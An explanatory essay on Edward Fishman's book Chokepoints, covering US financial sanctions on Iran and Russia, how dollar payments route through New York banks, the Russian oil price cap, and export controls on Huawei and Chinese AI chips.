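# Edward Fishman's Chokepoints: financial sanctions, chip export controls and the competition over AI computing power

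## What the book argues and how a chokepoint gives a government power

Edward Fishman's *Chokepoints: American Power in the Age of Economic Warfare* (2025) is a history of how the United States came to rely on sanctions and export controls against rival states. Sanctions forbid dealings with a named person, firm or country. Export controls forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. Fishman argues that over about two decades American officials learned to severely damage a foreign economy without sending warships, by shutting it out of things that almost every large business in the world needs. The most important is the dollar, and another is advanced chip technology.

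Most of the book narrates four campaigns: the pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme from 2006, the sanctions on Russia after it seized Crimea in 2014, the technology controls on China that began in Donald Trump's first term, and the much larger measures against Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The opening part explains how the chokepoints formed. The closing part covers the fragmenting of the world economy and ends with Fishman's claim that economic interdependence, economic security and geopolitical competition cannot all last together. Sanctions on terrorists and human-rights abusers get little room. Fishman told the lawyer Scott Anderson in an interview that he focused on the four campaigns because officials invented most of today's economic weapons in them and then reused those weapons elsewhere, for instance against Venezuela (Anderson and Fishman, *Lawfare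 Daily*, 2025).

Fishman took part in some of what he describes. A week after leaving college he joined the Treasury as assistant to the official who ran its sanctions policy. At the State Department he worked on Iran sanctions up to the interim nuclear deal of November 2013, and the next year he helped to create the first Russia sanctions programme and negotiate it with the European Union. He now directs the Greenberg Center for Geoeconomics at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and also advises companies and invests in technology start-ups, according to a speaker's biography, LSTA's *Edward Fishman*. The main narrative leaves out his own role; as Anderson pointed out, readers learn of it from the author's note and the acknowledgements. Zerden (2025), in *A Primer on 21st-Century Economic Weapons*, thought the chapters on 2014 were the best in the book because Fishman was there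 and knew the decision-makers. But he is also judging policies he helped to run, which matters most where he calls one of them a success.

### From the blockade to the chokepoint

Economic warfare is much older than the dollar. Fishman borrows his definition from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1958 described it as damaging another country by economic means, or threatening to, in order to pressure it. Sanctioning a bank, unlike bombing it, is economic rather than conventional war.

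The book's introduction, which appears in Marketplace's *“Chokepoints” looks at the rewards and risks of modern U.S. economic warfare* (2025), begins at the Bosphorus, the strait that runs through Istanbul. Sparta ended the Peloponnesian War by destroying the Athenian fleet, seizing the strait and cutting off Athens's grain. In December 2022, a long line of oil tankers was stuck at the same strait, though no navy had stopped them. Western governments had just barred their firms from shipping, insuring or financing Russian oil sold above $60 a barrel. Turkish officials feared an uninsured spill, so they wanted extra proof of insurance from each ship. The US government had not intended the delay. Fishman said in ChinaTalk's *American Power in the Age of Economic Warfare* that its sanctions office needed days of diplomacy to get the tankers moving.

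Fishman argues that until the mid-2000s, a government that wanted to put heavy economic pressure on a rival needed broad international backing, which in modern times meant the United Nations, or a navy, and usually both. The embargo on Iraq had both. After Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN banned trade with Iraq, and for thirteen years sailors from twenty countries, under an American commander, patrolled the waters off Iraqi ports around the clock. They inspected cargoes and sometimes sent oil samples to a laboratory to trace their origin, as Fishman recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Economic Warfare, With Edward Fishman*. Saddam stayed in power and skimmed money from the oil trade, and by 2001 many in Washington had concluded that sanctions do not work. Fishman thinks they were partly wrong, since inspectors later found that the embargo had badly hampered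 Iraq's weapons programmes. So the case for the newer method rests less on better results than on the fact that it needs neither a fleet nor a Security Council vote.

Fishman uses "chokepoint" to mean a part of the world economy that one state, or a group of close allies, dominates and that has few if any substitutes. A government that controls one can cut off a foreigner's access by legal order. He compares the arrival of this ability to that of air power, which let states bomb a city without first fighting their way into it and made the decision to attack easier.

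### Three tests

Market dominance is common but usually gives a government little power over anyone. Fishman sets three tests for a real chokepoint in his 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *How to Fight an Economic War*. The controlling country or coalition must hold a near-monopoly. The target must be unable to find a substitute in the short term. Cutting off access must also hurt the target far more than it hurts the country that does it.

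Each of Fishman's examples of failure has a different cause. American tariffs fail because the United States, though the world's largest importer, takes only about 13 percent of global imports, so an exporter that loses the American market can still sell elsewhere. Brazil and China both set records for total exports in 2025 despite the tariffs. Medical masks fail because other producers can replace the lost supply. China supplied about three-quarters of American mask imports when the pandemic began, and the shortage was acute, but within a year US factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Tariffs on Canada fail because they would also hurt the United States. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports there and can't quickly redirect them, but by one estimate that he cites, a 25 percent tariff would cost Americans about $700 per household. The Trump administration exempted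 most Canadian goods.

The dollar qualifies as a chokepoint on Fishman's figures because it is on one side of nearly 90 percent of all foreign-exchange transactions. Every such transaction involves two currencies, so the shares of all currencies add up to 200 percent, and the dollar's lead is much smaller on other measures. *International Financial Messaging Systems*, a report for the US Congress (Wong and Nelson 2021), puts the dollar at 40.1 percent of payment messages by value on the main international network, against 34.7 percent for the euro. Central banks hold 57 percent of their reserves in dollars. The dollar's near-monopoly is in its role as a go-between for other currencies. It is hard to replace in that role because of network effects, meaning that a currency is useful for trade mainly because everyone else already uses it.

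Fishman says a single American firm, Nvidia, has over 85 percent of the AI chip market. In a January 2026 interview, Brussels Economic Security Review's *Edward Fishman on the evolution of economic statecraft*, he put its share of advanced AI chip designs at about 80 percent. Either figure meets his first test. He is confident that substitutes would be hard to develop, ranking advanced chip technology among the American chokepoints that are "far harder to overcome than China's", but he doesn't estimate how long a rival would need. The balance of pain is the least certain part, because chip companies lose sales in China whenever Washington tightens the rules, and the essay doesn't estimate that loss or compare it with the harm to China.

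The clearest figures are for Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, cars and missiles. China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's supply, and a new mining project typically takes nine years to reach production. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of the supply of just one of these metals, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. The first figure is export revenue and the second is a modelled loss of output, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain.

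### One payment through New York

Suppose an Indian company sells rice to a Saudi importer, an example Fishman gave in Diggle and Bartholomew's *How are the US and China weaponising the global economy?* (2025). The Saudi bank has no rupees and the Indian bank has no use for riyals. Both hold dollars, usually in a correspondent account, which is an account that one bank keeps at another in order to make payments. With the payment systems that Wong and Nelson describe, the money moves roughly like this:

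1. The importer asks its bank in Riyadh to pay. The bank takes riyals from the importer's account and draws on the dollars it holds at a bank in New York.
2. The Riyadh bank sends an instruction to its New York correspondent to pay the New York correspondent of a bank in Mumbai.
3. The first New York bank reduces the Riyadh bank's balance and transfers the dollars to the second, for example over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's own payment system.
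4. The second New York bank adds the dollars to the Mumbai bank's balance and notifies it.
5. The Mumbai bank changes the dollars into rupees and pays the rice exporter.

No dollars have left the United States. Two foreign banks have had their balances changed on the books of two American ones.

SWIFT is used at steps 2 and 4. It is a Belgian cooperative, owned by its member banks, that carries standardised payment instructions among more than 11,000 institutions but does not transfer the money. A bank cut off from SWIFT can still make payments, though slowly and awkwardly, whereas a bank whose correspondent accounts are closed loses its access to dollars. Different governments control the two measures. SWIFT describes itself as neutral, with no authority to make sanctions decisions, and as a Belgian company it follows EU law. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 because an EU regulation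 required it to. The United States still has indirect influence over SWIFT. Wong and Nelson note that Congress had authorised sanctions on messaging services that kept certain Iranian banks connected.

US law applies at step 3. The New York banks are American, so they must refuse a payment for anyone under US sanctions. A foreign company that sends such a payment through them can also be penalized. In 2026 the Indian group Adani Enterprises agreed to pay $275 million to settle apparent breaches of Iran sanctions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). Adani had bought liquefied petroleum gas that came from Iran and sent more than $192 million in dollar payments through US banks. The Departments of Commerce, Treasury and Justice had warned about this kind of exposure in their *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), which covers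 the duties of people and firms based abroad.

Primary sanctions need some American link. If a bank in Dubai deals with Iran's Bank Melli in a currency other than the dollar and no US bank takes part, there is no such link. Under secondary sanctions, Washington can still threaten to cut the Dubai bank off from the US financial system if it keeps dealing with Bank Melli. Fishman calls this a "binary choice" between doing business with the target and doing business with the United States.

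The US government can also bar a foreign bank from holding correspondent accounts at American banks. In August 2026 the Treasury proposed a rule that would do this to Banque Misr's operations in the United Arab Emirates, as the law firm Willkie reported in *FinCEN and OFAC target Banque Misr UAE* (2026). The Treasury estimated that the bank had processed about $1.8 billion for companies with suspected ties to Iran's covert banking networks.

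### Why companies do the enforcing

No government could check every payment in the world. Compliance officers at banks and other companies do it, and Fishman calls these firms the infantry of American economic warfare. Their reasons are mostly commercial. As an illustration (the formula is a simplification and does not come from the book), a firm will comply when

*pF* + *qL* > *G*

where *F* is the fine for a violation and *p* the chance of having to pay it, *L* is what the firm would lose without access to the chokepoint and *q* the chance of that happening, and *G* is the profit from dealing with the target. Take a bank that earns $20 million a year from Iranian clients and $3 billion a year from business that needs dollars. A 1 percent chance of losing the dollar business costs it $30 million a year in expectation, so it should drop the Iranians even if nobody ever fines it. Where *L*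 is that large, a threat can work without being very likely.

The threat of sanctions has to be believable. In the 1990s Congress passed a law threatening to penalize foreign companies that invested in Iranian energy, and the French oil company Total invested anyway. The US government backed down, and other firms learned that the probability of being punished, *q*, was close to zero.

Fishman names two conditions that changed this calculation. One is the globalisation of the 1990s, which raised *L*. The dollar had been central to the Western economy since 1944, and from 1974 a deal with Saudi Arabia helped keep oil priced in dollars. But China and the Soviet bloc stayed largely outside that system until the Cold War ended. Fishman told Anderson that dollar sanctions would have harmed the Soviet Union much less than they can harm Russia today.

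The other condition is a legal system able to punish violators. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the Treasury new powers against foreign banks. Between 2010 and 2014, American authorities fined Standard Chartered about $1 billion, HSBC about $2 billion and BNP Paribas nearly $9 billion, which wiped out BNP Paribas's net income for the year. New York's financial regulator also threatened to withdraw each bank's licence to operate there, Fishman told ChinaTalk. Before that, banks could treat a sanctions penalty as a cost of doing business. Zerden, a former Treasury official, complains that the book understates the role of enforcement and mentions the largest fine only briefly, while it closely follows the diplomats and their visits to foreign capitals. Fishman gave the fines much more weight in his interviews, which are probably a better guide than the book on this point.

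Leaving enforcement to companies makes it imprecise. A firm cannot observe *p* or *q*, so it guesses, and a cautious one will refuse legal business. Anderson noted that the shipping company Maersk cut its Russian traffic in 2022 by more than the rules required and more than Washington wanted. Other industries are less cautious than banking. An oil company that pulls out at the first sanction looks unreliable to every other risky country where it hopes to drill, and ExxonMobil left its joint venture with Russia's Rosneft only after the US government had made the project illegal. Fishman said in March 2025 that chipmakers had never faced a fine big enough to hurt their results, had not built the compliance departments that banks have, and had a giant market in China.

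## Cutting Iran and Russia off from the dollar system

The US Treasury first tried the method on a small bank in Macau. In 2005 it used one of its post-2001 powers to name Banco Delta Asia a "primary money laundering concern" for its dealings with North Korea, and signalled that it would bar the bank from the American financial system. Before it did so, the authorities in Macau took control of the bank and froze $25 million of North Korean money. Fishman recounts in an excerpt published by The Wire China that banks elsewhere in Asia then dropped their North Korean customers for fear of coming under scrutiny next. But North Korea walked out of nuclear talks and tested its first nuclear device the following year, as Jamie Martin points out in a critical review for the London Review of Books. Martin thinks the sanctions may even have made a test more likely.

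### Iran's banks and its oil money

Stuart Levey, who ran the Treasury's office for terrorism and financial intelligence, thought the same fear could isolate Iran. An American embargo had kept Iranian banks from holding accounts in the United States since the mid-1990s, but a loophole that bankers called the U-turn let Iran go on trading in dollars. A dollar payment from an Iranian bank to a business partner in Europe or Asia could pass through a foreign bank's correspondent account in New York and leave again.

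From 2006 Levey visited the heads of the world's largest banks, helped by the contacts of his boss Henry Paulson, a former head of Goldman Sachs. He brought evidence that Iranian banks were asking their partners to delete any sign of Iran from payment records. This practice, called stripping, is illegal in the United States, where nearly all the large banks did business. A senior executive at Standard Chartered swore at the Americans and asked what right they had to tell the rest of the world whom to deal with. Still, within eighteen months nearly all the largest banks had stopped handling Iranian transactions, though neither their own governments nor the UN required it. In November 2008 the Treasury closed the U-turn exemption.

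Some smaller banks, especially in Dubai, kept their Iranian accounts, and Iran needed only a few of them to reach the dollar. Washington then threatened to cut off any foreign bank that dealt with a blacklisted Iranian one, and the Gulf banks gave in too. *book notes chokepoints*, a LessWrong forum post that summarizes Fishman's book in detail, links this step to shortages of machinery, raw materials and medicine and to 40 percent inflation. European oil companies such as Shell and Total also left Iran, but Chinese companies took their place and the oil kept flowing.

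Buyers paid for Iranian oil through Iran's central bank. Sanctions on the bank would have made the oil almost impossible to buy, and some forecasters expected that to push the world price past $200 a barrel. Barack Obama, who faced re-election in 2012 with a weak economy, resisted the sanctions, but Congress wanted more pressure on Iran. In 2011, 92 senators signed a letter calling for tougher action, according to City Journal, and the Senate later voted unanimously to sanction the central bank.

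Under the compromise, foreign banks could keep processing payments for Iranian oil if their country "significantly reduced" its purchases every six months, so sales would shrink in steps instead of stopping at once. The money also had to stay abroad, in escrow accounts. An Indian refinery, for example, would pay into an account at an Indian bank, and Iran could spend the balance only on permitted goods such as food and medicine. More than $100 billion of Iranian oil money ended up in such accounts. In 2012, the EU banned imports of Iranian oil, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and Iran's oil exports fell by 40 percent.

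The rial collapsed, and some staple foods doubled in price within a year. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to trade limits on the nuclear programme for sanctions relief. Under the 2015 deal, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, dismantled centrifuges and accepted inspections.

Fishman credits the sanctions with a "psychological shift" among Iran's elite. Martin considers this the most plausible case of sanctions forcing a major diplomatic turn, but complains that Fishman doesn't explain how economic pain changed the calculations of Ayatollah Khamenei, who had the final say. The threat of military attack may also have mattered. Luck played a part too. *book notes chokepoints* observes that Rouhani owed much of his victory to one televised debate, and that one of his main rivals was a hardline nuclear negotiator.

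### The fine on BNP Paribas

Fishman told Anderson that the French bank BNP Paribas blatantly broke the sanctions because its managers thought the profits would outweigh any penalty. For example, a bank that earned $100 million from sanctioned clients and saw a one-in-ten chance of a $200 million fine would have an expected penalty of only $20 million, so it would keep the clients.

In 2014 BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion. With a fine of that size and the same odds, the expected penalty in the example is $890 million, almost nine times the profit. The bank should now drop the clients unless it puts the chance of a fine below about 1.1 percent. (Only the $8.9 billion is a real figure here.)

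The fine also made the sanctions hard to undo. The 2015 deal allowed European companies back into Iran, and Secretary of State John Kerry personally reassured them. But many stayed away because they remembered the fines and knew that the next president might bring the sanctions back. Levey, by then HSBC's chief legal officer, publicly objected that Washington was urging European banks to do things that remained illegal for American ones. Iran therefore got less relief than it had bargained for, which weakened the case for making such a deal again.

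### Iran since 2018

Donald Trump left the nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed the sanctions with almost no foreign support. Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel, Instex, so that their companies could trade with Iran without dollars. It handled one transaction before they closed it in 2023. Iran's economy again declined steeply, and Fishman told Anderson that this proves the United States can do devastating damage alone.

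The political result was the opposite of 2015, with Iran enriching uranium faster and removing international inspectors. Fishman attributes the difference to the lack of a coalition. The other major powers had backed the earlier talks, and as an official he had found it much easier to press Asian banks when he could cite a Security Council resolution. That is plausible, but Iran also had a simpler reason to refuse in 2018, since Washington had just abandoned a deal that Iran had kept.

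The United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in 2025 and began a wider war on 28 February 2026. Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, oil prices jumped, and within weeks the Treasury was waiving sanctions on Iranian oil shipments to lower prices. In April the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports. In June the two governments signed an interim agreement, reported in ABC11's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could immediately begin selling oil freely. The two governments had 60 days to reach a final deal.

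They didn't reach one, and in August Washington threatened secondary sanctions on anyone who kept trading with Iran. The first round left out the Chinese banks suspected of handling Iran's oil trade. "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked (Lawder and Pamuk, 2026, *US threatens countries doing business with Iran, but holds off on penalties*). His question shows how much threatening a large Chinese bank differs from threatening a Dubai bank, since cutting the Chinese bank off from the dollar would also hurt American banks and companies.

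By 2 December the Treasury had sanctioned 1,700 targets since February 2025, and Bessent said the campaign had halted Iran's oil trade (Shalal, *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*, 2026). The rial had fallen to a record low of three million to the dollar (Fitzgerald, *US Treasury says progress made in isolating Iran's economy*, 2026). It is hard to say how much of this the financial measures caused, because Iran was also at war and under a naval blockade, which dollar sanctions were supposed to make unnecessary. The pressure had not produced a settlement. In late November Iran's chief negotiator refused to talk until Washington met seven conditions, which state media said included an end to the sanctions and the blockade (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Insists No Talks with the US Until Its Conditions Are Met*, 2026).

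### Russia after Crimea

Russia was a much larger target than Iran, and it supplied about a third of the EU's imported oil and gas. After it seized Crimea in 2014, Western governments first sanctioned businessmen and officials close to Vladimir Putin, hoping they would restrain him. One of them, the head of the state railways, said he was flattered to be on the list. European governments accepted stronger measures only after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine that July, killing 298 people, 193 of them Dutch.

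The new sanctions were deliberately narrow. Large state banks such as Sberbank and VTB could still make dollar payments, but they could no longer raise money from Western investors, even to refinance old debts. Oil companies could keep exporting but lost access to Western technology for Arctic, deepwater and shale drilling. American officials wanted to limit Russia's future growth without causing an immediate shock, as Zerden notes.

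The shock came anyway, mostly from falling oil prices. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell from $111 to $62 a barrel between June and December 2014, and the ruble fell with it. Any estimate of how much the sanctions contributed to Russia's crisis that winter has to account for the drop in oil prices. The central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, raised interest rates sharply, and the economy recovered after a short contraction.

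Russia also prepared for harsher sanctions by building its own financial messaging system and moving the processing of domestic card payments inside the country. When Visa and Mastercard pulled out in 2022, Russians could still use their old cards in Russia.

### The reserve freeze of 2022

American intelligence agencies concluded in autumn 2021 that Putin was preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which gave Western governments several months to plan. Their package for the first day of the war would cut Russia's second-largest bank off from the dollar, restrict technology exports and sanction more oligarchs, but it left out energy. Putin invaded on 24 February 2022 despite the threat.

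Within days the allies went much further, removing a number of Russian banks from SWIFT and freezing around $300 billion that the Russian central bank held abroad. The freeze barred the institutions holding these reserves from letting the central bank use them. A central bank normally supports a falling currency by selling dollars or euros and buying its own currency, so the freeze took away much of Russia's means of defending the ruble. Russia had kept a large share of its reserves in euros because it did not expect Europe to act.

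Nabiullina raised interest rates to 20 percent and restricted the movement of money out of the country. The forecasts of collapse proved wrong, largely because oil was still bringing in about $1 billion a day. A country with a large trade surplus keeps earning foreign currency even when it can't access its savings. By 2024 the Russian economy was growing by 4.3 percent, according to Martin's review in the London Review of Books.

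Western governments have since used the frozen reserves to finance loans for Ukraine, Fishman told Anderson. In December 2025 the EU, where most of the money is held, made its freeze indefinite, so it no longer depended on a vote every six months.

### Capping the price of Russian oil

Western leaders spared Russian oil because inflation was already near a forty-year high in the United States. A ban could also have failed on its own terms. Suppose Russia sells 5 million barrels a day at $80 each and earns $400 million. If a ban cuts its sales to 4 million barrels and drives the world price to $100, Russia still earns $400 million, while everyone else pays a quarter more for oil. If Russia keeps selling 5 million barrels but gets only $60 for each, it earns $300 million and the world price need not rise. (The volumes and price changes are illustrative.)

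Following this reasoning, US officials suggested a price cap in April 2022 but set it aside because they feared a quarrel with Europe over secondary sanctions. In May the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced an embargo on Russian oil and a ban on European services for ships that carried it anywhere else. The services ban alarmed US officials because insurers in a single British-based association covered about 95 percent of the world's tankers, and much of Russia's oil might have been stranded without them. US officials persuaded the Europeans to allow the services for oil sold below a set price.

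Poland and the Baltic states wanted a cap near $30, close to the cost of production. Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which have large shipping industries, wanted more than $70. Governments settled on $60 two days before the rules took effect in December.

*book notes chokepoints* reports that by the middle of 2023 Russian oil was selling for about $30 a barrel less than Brent, and Russia's oil revenue was roughly half what it had been a year earlier. The cap doesn't explain the whole drop, since 2022 had been a year of very high prices and the EU had stopped buying most Russian oil. Evasion then grew as Russia assembled a "shadow fleet" of tankers with unclear owners and insurance from outside the G7 countries. The cap is enforced through Western insurers, so it can't be applied to tankers that don't need them. Some of the fleet's tankers also switch off their tracking devices or transfer oil to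 other ships at sea.

### Did the sanctions work?

Three academic reviewers of *Chokepoints* all saw limits to what economic weapons can achieve. Michael Mastanduno, a political scientist at Dartmouth, wrote in *Business Economics* that the book's cases show how much damage these weapons can do, but that the weapons have a disappointing record of turning damage into influence. Chris Clague made a similar argument in *Survival*. Katja Bego, in *International Affairs*, stressed that sanctions have little effect on a government willing to endure them.

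Fishman puts much of the blame on how American officials used sanctions. He told Anderson that the US military plans for every contingency and rehearses its plans, whereas sanctions officials rush to a meeting when a crisis breaks and trade ideas with little analysis behind them. Under that pressure they become too cautious, especially about oil. In the book, he argues that White House officials would have "wider latitude" if they worried less about gasoline prices. He thinks Joe Biden made a mistake in 2022 by promising to keep the sanctions from raising prices at the pump, because the promise signaled to Putin that his most important industry was safe. Fishman would create a government department for economic statecraft and impose much harsher sanctions on fewer countries.

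The argument for early, forceful sanctions fits Russia fairly well but Iran badly. In both 2014 and 2022 the West left most of Russia's oil income alone at first, and nobody knows what early, forceful sanctions on it would have done. The campaign against Iran before the 2015 deal was gradual, with exemptions for oil buyers. The 2018 campaign was harsher, and Iran responded by expanding its nuclear work. Iran's record suggests that the target's belief in eventual relief matters at least as much as the force of the sanctions.

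There are political reasons to worry about fuel prices. Fishman concedes that inflation probably contributed heavily to Kamala Harris's defeat in the 2024 election, though he doubts that the Russia sanctions decided it. In March 2026 the Treasury waived some sanctions on Russian oil, as it did on Iranian oil, though Russia had made no concession.

### Do sanctions weaken the dollar?

In *Damming the Big Ocean*, a June 2026 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, the historian Quinn Slobodian calls the whole project of using chokepoints a failure that has left the United States more isolated and vulnerable. He argues that their repeated use pushes rivals to build alternatives and makes allies wary. He also faults Fishman for giving too little weight to ordinary people, who pay more for food and medicine while the ruling elite often escapes.

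Fishman accepts that sanctions can drive countries away from the dollar, but thinks the risk depends on who imposes them. In 2018 the Trump administration, acting alone, sanctioned the Russian oligarch Oleg Deripaska. His aluminium company Rusal nearly collapsed within days, aluminium prices soared and Washington backed down. Russia's central bank then moved its dollar holdings, mostly into euros but also into renminbi and gold. In 2022 Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen feared a much larger move away from the dollar if the United States froze Russia's reserves. This time the governments behind the euro, the pound and the yen joined in, so switching to those currencies offered no protection. Fishman says the dollar's use in international finance has since "skyrocketed", partly by displacing the euro.

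The payment data support Fishman. In SWIFT's monthly figures for 2025, the dollar accounted for close to half of payment messages by value, up from about 40 percent in 2021, while the euro accounted for around a quarter, down from about 35 percent. But the dollar's share of central banks' reserves has fallen slightly since the freeze, from about 59 percent at the end of 2021, according to the International Monetary Fund, to 57 percent in 2026, according to Fishman. The dollar's growing share of payments may also be partly due to the steep rise in American interest rates in 2022 and 2023, which made dollars more attractive to hold.

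*Chokepoints and the resilience of American power* (2026), a post on the blog Naked Keynesianism, accepts Slobodian's point about incentives but replies that leaving the dollar is much harder than wanting to leave it. Alternatives are costly and partial, and the post argues that American military power also supports the dollar system.

Fishman thinks a parallel payment system is a more likely threat than a new dominant currency. China has launched a digital renminbi and helped develop mBridge, a platform on which countries can settle payments in their central banks' digital currencies without using dollars. China is the largest trading partner of 120 countries. If a war over Taiwan led Washington to cut China off from the dollar system, those countries would need another way to pay, and a working platform would make it much easier for them to defy Washington.

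Independent refineries in China, most of them in Shandong province, already give Iran and Russia a smaller way around sanctions. They buy large quantities of Iranian and Russian oil at a discount, and Washington has little to threaten them with because they operate outside the dollar system.

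## From Huawei to AI chips: export controls built on the same model

Fishman presents the chip controls as a repeat of the campaign against Iran, with the Commerce Department using chip technology as the Treasury had used the dollar. The target was Huawei, a Chinese company that makes phones and equipment for mobile networks. In April 2019 Britain decided to let Huawei help build its 5G network, although American officials had warned that they might stop sharing intelligence with Britain. Matt Pottinger, the top China expert on Donald Trump's National Security Council, feared that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on other countries or shut down their networks in a crisis. The Treasury did not support a tougher policy on China, so Pottinger turned to Commerce.

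### Closing the gap in the Huawei ban

In May 2019 Commerce put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that companies need a special licence to export to. The restriction covered goods made in the United States and foreign goods with a large share of American content, generally more than 25 percent of their value. It barely affected Huawei's business, according to the excerpt from the book in The Wire China. Chipmakers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could sell to Huawei as before. American chipmakers with factories abroad also did well, while those that manufactured at home lost a customer. Commerce weakened the restriction further by issuing a series of 90-day licences that let Huawei keep buying some American technology.

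Washington had run into the same problem with Iran and used secondary sanctions to deal with it. Commerce officials found an equivalent in the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), which dates from 1959 and originally covered missile parts and other sensitive goods that foreign factories made with American technology. Lobbyists for the American chip industry helped develop the idea because they wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ban.

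The FDPR extended US export controls to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. A phone chip designed by Huawei and manufactured in Taiwan by TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, would contain hardly any American parts, so a rule based on content wouldn't cover it. But Huawei would design it with American software and TSMC would make it with American machines. Under the version of the FDPR that Commerce issued on 15 May 2020, that was enough to require a licence. Nearly all advanced chips depended on such tools. In August Commerce tightened the rule and stopped issuing the temporary licences.

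TSMC now had to choose between selling to Huawei and buying American technology. Huawei was its second-largest customer after Apple and brought in more than 15 percent of its revenue. As a rough illustration, if TSMC's revenue were 100, dropping Huawei would cost it 15, minus whatever other customers paid for the spare capacity. Keeping Huawei would put the other 85 at risk, because TSMC needs American machines and software to make advanced chips for anyone. On these numbers, TSMC should defy Washington only if it thinks the chance of being cut off is below about 18 percent (15 divided by 85). TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

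Fishman thinks using the rule was riskier than the earlier threats against banks. Manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung had less experience complying with American sanctions and more political influence at home, and China could retaliate in ways that Iran could not. Attorney General William Barr argued most forcefully for going ahead. He told Trump that if Huawei came to dominate the next generation of the internet, China would gain far more economic leverage than sanctions gave the United States.

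### Britain's reversal

In January 2020 Trump had phoned Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, to ask him to exclude Huawei, and hung up when he refused. Within days of the new rule in May, Britain began an emergency review. Without advanced chips, nobody could be sure how well Huawei's equipment would work or whether the company could maintain it. In July Johnson banned Huawei from the 5G network. British operators had to stop buying its equipment by the end of the year and remove all existing equipment by 2027, at a cost of some £2 billion and a delay of up to three years.

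Fishman gives the FDPR much of the credit, but he also reports that the British government was still wavering when China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on 30 June, so the two causes are hard to separate. Britain was also not typical of American allies. *Backfire* (2025), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, counted nine allies, including South Korea, Italy and Spain, that still had Huawei equipment in their 5G networks in September 2025 with no plan to remove it completely.

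### From one company to a whole country

The Biden administration used the FDPR on a larger scale. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Commerce applied versions of the rule to all of Russia and exempted countries that adopted similar controls. That October, it announced controls on China's access to advanced computing. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, explains how the new rules worked.

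The controls required a licence to send China the most advanced chips, including those used for AI, and computers that contain them. The FDPR extended this requirement to chips made abroad. An AI chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan can travel to Shanghai without entering the United States, but the seller still needs an American licence. A stricter version of the FDPR applied to twenty-eight Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

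The rules were also meant to stop China from making such chips itself. They restricted sales of chipmaking machines and their components, and barred American citizens and companies from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence. "Support" included servicing a machine, so an American engineer at a Chinese factory could break the law by doing routine maintenance. Within weeks, many American engineers and executives in China's chip industry resigned, were dismissed or moved to other posts.

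American companies didn't make all the equipment that advanced chip factories needed. ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan made some of it, and could in principle have built versions without American technology and sold them to China. Washington therefore needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales too, and both had reportedly agreed by December 2022 to adopt their own controls. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC received one-year licences for their factories in China. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment were down 40 percent in November 2022.

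### Sanctions that aren't meant to end

Fishman said in an interview with the Brussels Economic Security Review that his colleagues in the Obama administration would have rejected any proposal to use sanctions simply to hold back another country's economy. Sanctions put a country in a "penalty box" that it could leave by changing its conduct, as Iran did in 2015. The controls on Chinese technology instead had what Fishman calls structural goals. Trump's officials did not expect Xi Jinping to give up his ambitions, so they made little effort to offer him a way out. The Biden administration took the same approach. Weeks before the October 2022 rules, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead.

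The change affects what counts as success. Damage to Iran's economy was useful only if it led Iran to make concessions, whereas a delay in China's chip industry achieves the purpose directly. Chip controls therefore avoid the most common criticism of sanctions, that they hurt countries without changing what their governments do. But a target with no hope of relief has a strong reason to pay for substitutes, even very expensive ones. Companies also have less reason to comply, because a firm that obeys a temporary ban can hope to get its customer back, while one that obeys a lasting ban cannot.

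Fishman's contrast oversimplifies Trump's own approach. The Commerce Department cited Huawei's alleged dealings with Iran to justify the 2019 listing, and Fishman attributes its timing to Trump's frustration that Xi had gone back on promises in trade talks. In 2025 Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's restricted H20 chip, reportedly in exchange for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. Officials may have meant the controls to be permanent, but a president could still relax them in return for concessions.

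### Are chip companies enforcing the rules?

In March 2025 Fishman told Anderson that Washington had become "a bit giddy" about export controls. He thought it could not yet rely on chip companies to enforce them, because the companies had never faced a painful fine and had a giant market in China. Congress had also given the industry $52 billion because it considered the industry vital to national security, and he said it would be awkward for the government to then fine a chip company $10 billion for selling to Huawei. This conflict between supporting the industry and punishing it grew in August 2025, when the government became a large shareholder in Intel.

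Fishman's claim about fines was a little too strong even when he made it. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over five years for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives in breach of the FDPR. In July 2025 the chip-software company Cadence agreed to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Both penalties were large, but BNP Paribas paid thirty times as much as Seagate.

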